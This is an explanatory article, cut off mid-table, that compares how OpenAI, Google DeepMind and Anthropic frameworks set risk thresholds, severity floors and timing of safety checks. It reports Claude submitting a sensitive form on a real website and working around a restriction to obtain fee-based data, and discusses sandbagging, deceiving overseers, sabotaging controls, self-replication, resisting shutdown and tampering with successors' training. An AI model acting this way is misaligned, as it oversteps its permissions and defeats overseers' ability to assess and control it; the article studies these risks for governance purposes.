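# How frontier AI safety frameworks sort risks by severity, before and after release

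## What frontier safety frameworks are and when their checks happen

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its most capable models. Anthropic (the maker of Claude) has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI (ChatGPT) has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind (Gemini) has the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy.

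The three frameworks cover a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Developers handle most other harms, from biased answers to bad advice about self-harm, through ordinary testing, usage rules and monitoring. This division would be easy to defend if the short list contained exactly the harms that nobody could repair afterwards. Whether it does depends partly on what developers check under the frameworks and when.

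### Models, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or review once a model reaches it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, is a typical example. A model reaches it if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The help must go beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could find then would not qualify. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set them, according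 to its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company identifies the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so.

A safeguard is a measure that makes an ability less likely to lead to harm. Google DeepMind sorts safeguards into security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures, which control what users can get out of the model. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse, filtering requests, and detecting misuse. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a critical capability level (CCL), the framework's threshold, as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody does anything to limit it. A model that reaches a CCL may therefore still be safe enough to release with safeguards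 in place. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

Companies test for the ability to cause harm because they can't count on an accident to warn them in time. Looking back on its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the problem as addressing risks that do not exist when the company writes the policy but could emerge rapidly. In September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026, they could browse the web, run code and take long series of actions by themselves, so incidents involving the earlier models would have been a poor guide to the later ones. Some dangers are also so severe that even one incident would do too much harm. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its framework,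 estimated that a new pathogen comparable to the most dangerous known agents could cause millions of deaths.

A model may fail a test that it would pass with better prompts or further training. To account for this, OpenAI planned to test the "worst known case", including copies of the model that its staff had tuned for a particular misuse and left without safeguards. A test also comes too late if a model passes it only once it is already dangerous, so Google DeepMind proposed "early warning evaluations" with a safety margin, meant to flag a model that might reach a CCL before the next round of tests. In 2024 the company aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort, including gains from better methods as well as more hardware) and after every three months of fine-tuning.

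### From 2023 to the current versions

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy was based on if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. The company called these graded sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

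OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December 2023. Under it, OpenAI scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if its score with safeguards in place was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, and that month sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, as METR recounts.

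The frameworks have since diverged. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2 that April, cut the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. It also narrowed the Tracked Categories, the areas that have thresholds, to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage restrictions and investigations of misuse. Five months later, version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework added a CCL for harmful manipulation, meaning the power to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The two definitions differ somewhat, but two leading developers made opposite decisions about such similar dangers within half a year, which suggests that choosing which harms get a threshold is not purely technical. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added Tracked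 Capability Levels (TCLs), which Flynn and colleagues present as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Anthropic made the largest change when version 3 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced most of the if-then structure. Anthropic explained that its models had come close to some thresholds without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed them, that governments had acted slowly, and that the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps that separation and states that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

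OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting version 2 of its framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two developments that had concerned the company: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The existing thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical.

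These policies began as voluntary promises. According to METR, California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic address these legal duties in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI notes that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently than the law does.

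### Four moments for a check

A developer can check a model during training, before internal use, before public release, and after release. During training, the model is still changing, and the developer can pause the run or tighten the conditions around it. In internal use, the model works for the company's own staff, often on code or AI research. Public release gives outsiders access, and the developer can then watch what people do with the model and respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses a similar division into research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response.

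The table places the main checks on that line. A few entries come from earlier versions or companion documents rather than the current framework.

| Framework | During training | Before internal use | Before public release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards at Critical | Alignment tests | Safeguards at High | Reassessment on new evidence |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Repeated capability tests | Safety case for large-scale use at AI-research CCLs | Safety case at relevant CCLs | Misuse detection and response |
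| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Monitoring and sandboxing | Internal review | Risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | Risk Report every 3–6 months |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind reviews one before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant CCL. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Flynn and colleagues extend the requirement to large internal deployments because these can also be dangerous. OpenAI has been moving toward a similar check even earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior.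 OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached.

Internal use carries risk even though outsiders cannot misuse a model that only employees can reach, because the model can itself act on the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its policy also covers a slower danger, in which models used inside an AI company manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly includes a review process before internal deployment.

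### Where the usual summary goes wrong

The usual summary of frontier safety frameworks is that developers check catastrophic risks before release and monitor everything else afterwards, and this accurately describes a good part of the frameworks. OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's safety case review both work as release conditions, which a company must meet before it offers a model to outside users.

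But several checks on catastrophic risk happen well before release or don't depend on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model that reaches Critical during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

Anthropic's version 3 differs from the summary in another way, because its main assessment follows a set schedule rather than model releases. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the catastrophic risk from its models. It must also publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. For an internal model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after judging that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so outsiders may not see the analysis until the model has been in use for weeks.

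The other half of the summary is also imprecise, because developers test for many lesser harms before release. Flynn and colleagues write that Google DeepMind applies safety measures below its CCLs as a standard part of building a model. According to OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its 2024 launch. Pre-release tests for harms without a capability threshold, such as bias or self-harm advice, are baseline safety tests, and the frameworks don't make release depend on the results. That difference separates these harms from catastrophic ones more reliably than the timing of the tests.

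### Withdrawing a model and undoing a harm

A more serious problem is that readers may infer from the summary that anything a developer leaves until after release must be reversible. "Reversible" has two easily confused meanings here.

A release is withdrawable if the developer can end it. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access can shut off that access. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and whoever holds them may also be able to remove the safeguards, as Google DeepMind warned in 2024. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is why the frameworks emphasize security so heavily.

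The other is a property of the harm. A harm is remediable if someone can undo it or make up for it at a feasible cost and soon enough to help. Remediable harms include a wrong charge on a bank account but not a death.

A developer may be able to withdraw a model but not undo the harm it caused, or the reverse. Suppose a hosted model gives a user a workable method for making a pathogen. If the developer notices the next morning and shuts the model down completely, the user still has the method. Now suppose a model with published weights makes mistakes in invoices. Nobody can recall the model, but every customer who overpaid can get a refund.

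Withdrawing a model prevents further cases of harm but doesn't undo existing ones, so it helps more when harm builds up over many small errors than when a single case can be severe. If a model handles a million invoices a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, withdrawing it after three days leaves 3,000 errors, which are tedious but possible to correct. If a model gives out a method for making a pathogen, withdrawing it a minute later doesn't take the method back, and that one method may be enough to cause severe harm.

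The frameworks touch on this distinction but don't state it explicitly. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other criteria, its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", which concerns the harm and not the release. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage by AI systems that would "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later catastrophe, and adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. On that reading, whether a harm can be remedied depends partly on how good the monitoring is, and a harm can become irreversible before any release. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. Such a pause keeps a model from the public but does not by itself stop the developer from using it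 internally, where unnoticed sabotage would do its damage.

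## How a kind of harm qualifies for a threshold

A developer sets a threshold for a danger only if it decides the danger is large enough. The severity floor of a framework or law is the smallest harm, in deaths or money, that it counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set this floor high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many harms below the floor.

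Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no figure for how severe a harm must be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The closest it comes to a number is a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google DeepMind's framework, now published under its parent company's name as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), ties CCLs to "severe" harm and the lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to harm that is "significant but not severe".

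California's SB 53 has a much lower floor and states it exactly. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
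- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's minimum is about 40 times California's for deaths and 200 times for financial damage.

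Suppose a model acting without human oversight attacks a power grid's control systems, and the blackout kills 200 people and destroys $5 billion of property. The table shows how each document would treat this case.

| Document | Severity floor | Does the blackout count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
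| Google, version 3.1 | "Severe" harm for CCLs, "significant" harm for TCLs, no figures | Unclear |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The most severe potential harms, no figure | Almost certainly not |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Yes, on both measures |

The blackout causes a tenth of OpenAI's minimum number of deaths and a fortieth of its minimum financial loss. Since meeting either minimum is enough, the blackout would qualify if it cost $300 billion, even with no more deaths. If Google judged the harm significant but not severe, no threshold in its framework would cover it, because Google has set TCLs for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) but not for cyberattacks.

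In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document on California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The blackout can therefore count as a catastrophe under one OpenAI document but fall short of severe harm under another.

The floor matters most when a company chooses which dangers to list. The threshold for a listed danger describes an ability and doesn't specify a number of deaths. If a model helped a novice make a known nerve agent and an attack with it killed 200 people, the toll would be below OpenAI's floor, but the model would still have reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry.

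### One disaster or many small harms

SB 53 counts harm per incident, which excludes some very large totals. If a chatbot with a billion users gave bad medical advice that led to one death a month for every ten million users, 100 people would die each month, or 1,200 a year. Each death would be a separate incident, so none would reach the statute's threshold. Bad advice is also not one of the statute's three forms. A single cyberattack that killed 51 people would qualify, but a thousand separate attacks that killed 50 each, 50,000 in all, would not unless one of them also destroyed more than $1 billion of property.

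OpenAI's definition does not mention single incidents. Deaths from the chatbot would reach 2,000 after 20 months, and OpenAI does not explain whether such a total would qualify. Parts of its framework suggest that totals can matter. At the High threshold, the risk it describes for cybersecurity is more attacks of existing kinds, and for biology and chemistry it is more likely and more frequent attacks with known agents. These are all deliberate attacks, though, and no Tracked Category covers a case like the chatbot's.

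Google's wording comes closest to adding harms up. Its threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1% to 3%, it adds 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. A model that enables 1,000 extra attacks a year, each killing two people, also adds 2,000. "At severe scale" could refer to the total or to each attack, and Google does not specify which.

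There are good reasons to treat a single disaster differently from harm that builds up slowly. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and emergency services that would cope with the same number of victims spread over years, and it is easier to trace to a model. When harm builds up slowly, the developer also has a chance to notice the first cases and fix the fault before most of the damage occurs, but only if somebody connects the cases. The chatbot's 100 deaths a month would be scattered over many countries, and each could look like an ordinary medical misfortune.

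### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is the only one of the three companies whose framework lists the conditions a danger must meet to get a threshold. They owe something to Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits in a footnote. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates satisfies this formula:

```
plausible AND measurable AND severe AND net new
AND (instantaneous OR irremediable)
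```

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. Each step must be believable, but the test doesn't measure how probable the pathway is. In the biological case, a model helps someone with basic training obtain, grow and release a known pathogen, which they would have failed to do without it. The harm need not have happened before. OpenAI treats past experience with its products as an important source of information on existing risks, but accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

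The measurability criterion requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt tests of the capability whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. A quiz on biology facts would be easy to score but would reveal little about whether a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI's own tests therefore cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

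Unlike the other four criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. A danger may fail this criterion because nobody has yet worked out a good test for it. A danger can also become harder to measure after a framework sets a threshold for it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

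To meet OpenAI's severity criterion, a capability needs only one plausible path to severe harm, so it can qualify even if nearly all of its misuse would be minor. For example, most people who misuse a model's hacking skills might steal a few passwords, but cybersecurity would still qualify because someone could use those skills to attack critical infrastructure.

OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce it without frontier AI. A harm that predates AI can still qualify, because the outcome may be new in its scale, its cost or who can achieve it. A well-funded state laboratory could produce dangerous pathogens in 2021, but if a model lets a novice do it, the outcome is net new because of who can achieve it. A familiar fraud could also count if it became cheap enough to aim at everyone in a country at once.

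The fixed date keeps a danger that grows in small steps from being missed. Say a novice had a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with 2021 tools, and each new model adds two percentage points. The fifth model raises the chance from 9% to 11%, which is a small change from the fourth model but eleven times the chance in 2021. The other companies use different baselines. Google compares with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best models of 2023, so help already available from a 2023 model doesn't count toward its threshold. But a fixed baseline filters out less as time passes, because almost any strong model can now do something that no tool could do in 2021.

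The last criterion is that the harm is instantaneous or irremediable. Under OpenAI's definition, once the outcome occurs, people either feel the severe harm immediately or cannot avoid it, because no feasible remedy exists. There are four possible combinations, and three of them qualify:

- A nerve-agent attack is fast and has no remedy for the dead, so it qualifies on both grounds.
- A cyberattack that freezes a country's payments for a week could do enormous damage at once. It would qualify even if the banks later restored every account from backups.
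- A slow process that nobody could stop after a certain point would qualify because it is irremediable, even if the harm took years to arrive.
- A slow harm that people could still repair would fail.

A risk of severe harm must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a Tracked Category. The last criterion requires the harm to be either fast or irreversible, so a fast harm can meet it even if the harm is reversible. A severe, permanent, entirely new harm with a clear causal pathway still doesn't become a Tracked Category if OpenAI has no test that tracks it.

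The criteria also leave room for judgment. A phrase such as "closely track" has no precise cutoff, so two careful reviewers could apply the same five criteria and come up with different lists. OpenAI decides which dangers qualify through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, drawing on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the account of how each Tracked Category could lead to severe harm.

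### Where the unmeasured dangers go

Capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could cause or contribute to severe harm may become Research Categories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025. OpenAI promises to study how each could cause harm, work on better tests and, where feasible, publish summaries of its findings. The framework also lists a possible response for each.

| Research Category | The ability, in brief | Possible response |
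|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a test method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copying itself, gaining resources and resisting shutdown | Turn it into a Tracked Category |
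| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | Require safeguards to withstand this ability if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create a radiological threat, or gain or speed up access to a nuclear one | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

A Research Category usually has no release condition of its own. The responses for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards can affect a release, but only when the same model has reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category. These entries would not stop the release of a model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but below High in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI reasons that some of these abilities do no direct harm but matter because they could defeat the safeguards on other dangers. That is sensible as long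 as the Tracked Categories cover every serious danger that a deceptive model could cause.

Even an obviously severe danger can lack a threshold, as the nuclear entry shows. Nuclear threats had a threshold in the 2023 framework, as part of a combined category with chemical and biological ones. In 2025, OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories, where it gives nuclear risks priority over radiological ones because it expects them to be much more severe. OpenAI explained the move by saying that building a bomb takes fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply, and that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Only the first reason suggests that the risk is smaller, since the second concerns OpenAI's ability to assess it. Even without a nuclear threshold, OpenAI still has safeguards, as it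 trains its models to refuse high-risk weapons questions and tests whether they do.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced the role of autonomous replication in their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework had a category for model autonomy, which the company later split in three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand those risks well enough. In October 2024, Anthropic had already replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing instead of automatic safeguards. It had come to believe that the level of replication it first had in mind did not call for stricter safeguards.

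Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) presented the Research Categories in OpenAI's revised framework as an addition, with new attention to models that hide their abilities, evade safeguards or prevent shutdown. According to Fortune (2025), several specialists praised the clearer categories and the stronger emphasis on these emerging threats, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were concerned about the changes. Both reactions are reasonable, because becoming a Research Category raised the status of sandbagging, which the first framework did not treat as a category, but lowered the status of nuclear weapons.

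### What the three companies put on their lists

The three lists overlap most on biological and chemical weapons and on automated AI research.

| Danger | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | One CCL and a lower TCL | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Same CCL and TCL as above | None |
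| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | One CCL | None |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical thresholds | Two CCLs | One threshold |
| Misalignment | Research Categories only | One TCL | One threshold |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | One CCL, marked exploratory | None |

OpenAI's column may soon be out of date because the company is rewriting its framework, which mostly dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still covers the same three Tracked Categories.

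Anthropic's current policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, Anthropic said at the time that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Version 3.4 took effect 21 months later and still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic may assess the danger anyway, since its Risk Reports must cover the four listed threats "at a minimum". Still, its policy does not define any level of cyber ability that would call for more protection, and cyber is the area in which OpenAI announced its first Critical model in September 2026.

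Even where all three companies have a threshold for a kind of harm, they set it at different levels. For biological and chemical weapons, the lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are similar. Both cover models that could help people with a basic technical background, such as, in Anthropic's example, an undergraduate science degree. Both companies also have a higher threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI's covers a model that could help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or that could complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's covers a model that could replace one of the world's few leading specialists (perhaps hundreds of people) on a team with millions of dollars to spend. Google has no separate threshold for novel weapons. Its second level is below the CCL and covers attacks that would do significant but not severe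 harm.

For automated AI research, the companies measure different things:

- OpenAI's High threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means either a superhuman AI researcher or a leap of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Google's lower CCL is a substantial acceleration over historical rates, without a number. The higher one is a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at roughly the same cost.
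- Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation.

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A doubling would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway process, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress.

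A danger can evidently get a threshold even if it causes deaths only through a long chain of later events. An AI system that speeds up AI research doesn't kill anyone directly, but the companies include this category in a list based on deaths and financial damage because of what could follow. OpenAI fears that new abilities would appear faster than people could identify and control the risks, and it describes the danger as potentially irremediable. Google calls the ability to speed up AI research a risk factor in several routes to severe harm.

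When a danger such as misalignment is poorly understood, OpenAI's approach delays setting a threshold, while under Google's and Anthropic's approaches the uncertainty can trigger one. OpenAI puts the abilities related to misalignment in Research Categories partly because it cannot yet measure them well. A model reaches Google's TCL if it is aware enough of its situation and good enough at avoiding basic oversight that, without further measures, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold applies once it is plausible that AI systems could carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences.

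Both approaches have drawbacks. If OpenAI made every poorly understood danger a Tracked Category, it would have to judge models against thresholds that nobody could specify, and the results would mean little. But a threshold based on what a company can't rule out is easy to reach and hard to leave, because the company must then prove that the danger is absent. That drawback is easiest to justify when the harm would be permanent. Waiting for a good test of a temporary harm risks, at worst, a period of damage that can be repaired, whereas the first clear evidence of a permanent harm may be the harm itself.

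### Persuasion as a test case

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they fail. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

OpenAI seems to have excluded persuasion because it did not see a plausible way for it to kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In the sentence that excludes persuasion, OpenAI also says that the framework is for risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and refers to the footnote that sets the minimum severity. OpenAI also left persuasion out of the Research Categories. If it thought that persuasion could cause severe harm but lacked a good test for it, a Research Category would have been the natural place, as it was for nuclear weapons. This is an inference, since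 OpenAI also gives itself discretion over what to include.

Whether persuasion meets the other criteria is debatable. A causal pathway is easy to describe. A government or political group could use a model to hold millions of personal conversations before an election. Propaganda is very old, but the result would be net new in scale and cost. The risk is harder to measure. Researchers can test whether a conversation changes someone's stated opinion, but a small change in a survey doesn't establish a measurable risk of severe harm. On the last criterion, the harm is often neither instantaneous nor irremediable, because opinions tend to change slowly and can change back. But an election decided by manipulation may put a government in power for years, and a false rumor can start a riot within hours.

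OpenAI relies on other measures, such as its rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, because it believes many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. Its examples are C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to record where a piece of media came from, and state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. There is a reasonable argument for this approach. Persuasive writing is useful in teaching, medicine and ordinary business, and a test before release can't easily distinguish a model that persuades people of true things from one that could persuade them of false ones. An influence operation also needs accounts, audiences and money, so platforms and investigators have several chances to stop it after the model is released.

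Still, these points don't show that persuasion should have no threshold. OpenAI tracks hacking skills even though they are useful to defenders as well as attackers. Monitoring and public measures can operate alongside a threshold, as they do for cyberattacks. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, although the harm from it would be indirect.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected, under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It", that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. He acknowledged that some of his criticisms applied to other developers too. Anthropic, for example, has no manipulation threshold either. It leaves concerns outside the catastrophic risks its policy covers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

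Deaths and dollars are also poor units for measuring the harm manipulation does. If a foreign government used a model to swing a national election and nobody died, the harm might never reach OpenAI's floor, however much it damaged the country's ability to govern itself. SB 53 would not count it either, because manipulation is not among the statute's three forms of incident. Google can count a political harm as severe without converting it into deaths or money, because it does not define "severe" by a number. But this also leaves outsiders with no figure against which to check Google's decision.

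Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, says research on the subject is at an early stage, and says it may change the definition substantially. It also concedes that harm from manipulation arrives more slowly and that society has workable defenses against large-scale misuse, which are two of the main arguments against having the threshold.

OpenAI and Google may therefore agree more about manipulation than their lists suggest. Slow harm that society can resist is close to what OpenAI's last criterion excludes, and OpenAI sets no threshold for a danger that fails any of its criteria. For Google, the slowness of the harm and society's ability to resist it determine only how much the company should spend on protecting the model's weights from theft, not whether manipulation gets a threshold. This fits Google DeepMind's (2025) description of its framework as a way to address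 risks in proportion to their severity.

Proportionality has had a limited effect on how Google treats manipulation. In version 3.1, the company raised its recommended security level for manipulation to "2+", the same level it recommends for biological weapons and cyberattacks. This level is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's points about slower harm and social defenses are now reasons for not setting the level even higher.

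OpenAI still has to account for harmful manipulation because the EU's Code of Practice names it as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It has to do this in its separate governance framework, which explains how its practices fit the code, rather than in the document that contains its capability thresholds.

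## What each framework requires once a threshold is crossed

When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. All three companies make this decision themselves, mostly on evidence from their own staff. They differ in when the safeguards must be in place and in how firmly they have promised to wait if the safeguards aren't ready.

### OpenAI's two reports

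OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release. It also applies the framework to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to existing models when a change in how people can use them, such as publishing the weights, makes the old assessment obsolete. OpenAI usually adds no further safety measures for a smaller or adjusted version of a model that was below High.

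Before release, each covered model goes through automated tests that OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

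The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive, a slower study that may include laboratory experiments, attacks by human experts or tests by outside organizations. Suppose the indicative threshold on a biology test is 70% and a model scores 74%. The group might accept that the model has reached High, or it might first commission a laboratory study to find out whether the model provides practical help. The group considers how reliable the test is as well as the score.

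If the model has crossed the threshold, the group needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors would stop them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that might cause harm by itself, OpenAI can argue, for example, that the model can't carry out long tasks alone or lacks the permissions it would need. One sound argument can be enough for a given route to harm.

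In 2023, OpenAI planned to judge safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low capability score even if a well-known trick would make it answer.

After reading both reports, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. It tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as the risk allows. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

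OpenAI involves outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available, and their findings are one part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a closer arrangement in which four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

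### Why Critical applies before release

OpenAI rates an ability High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse and Critical if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. The table gives the key wording for biology and cybersecurity. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about.

| Category | High | Critical |
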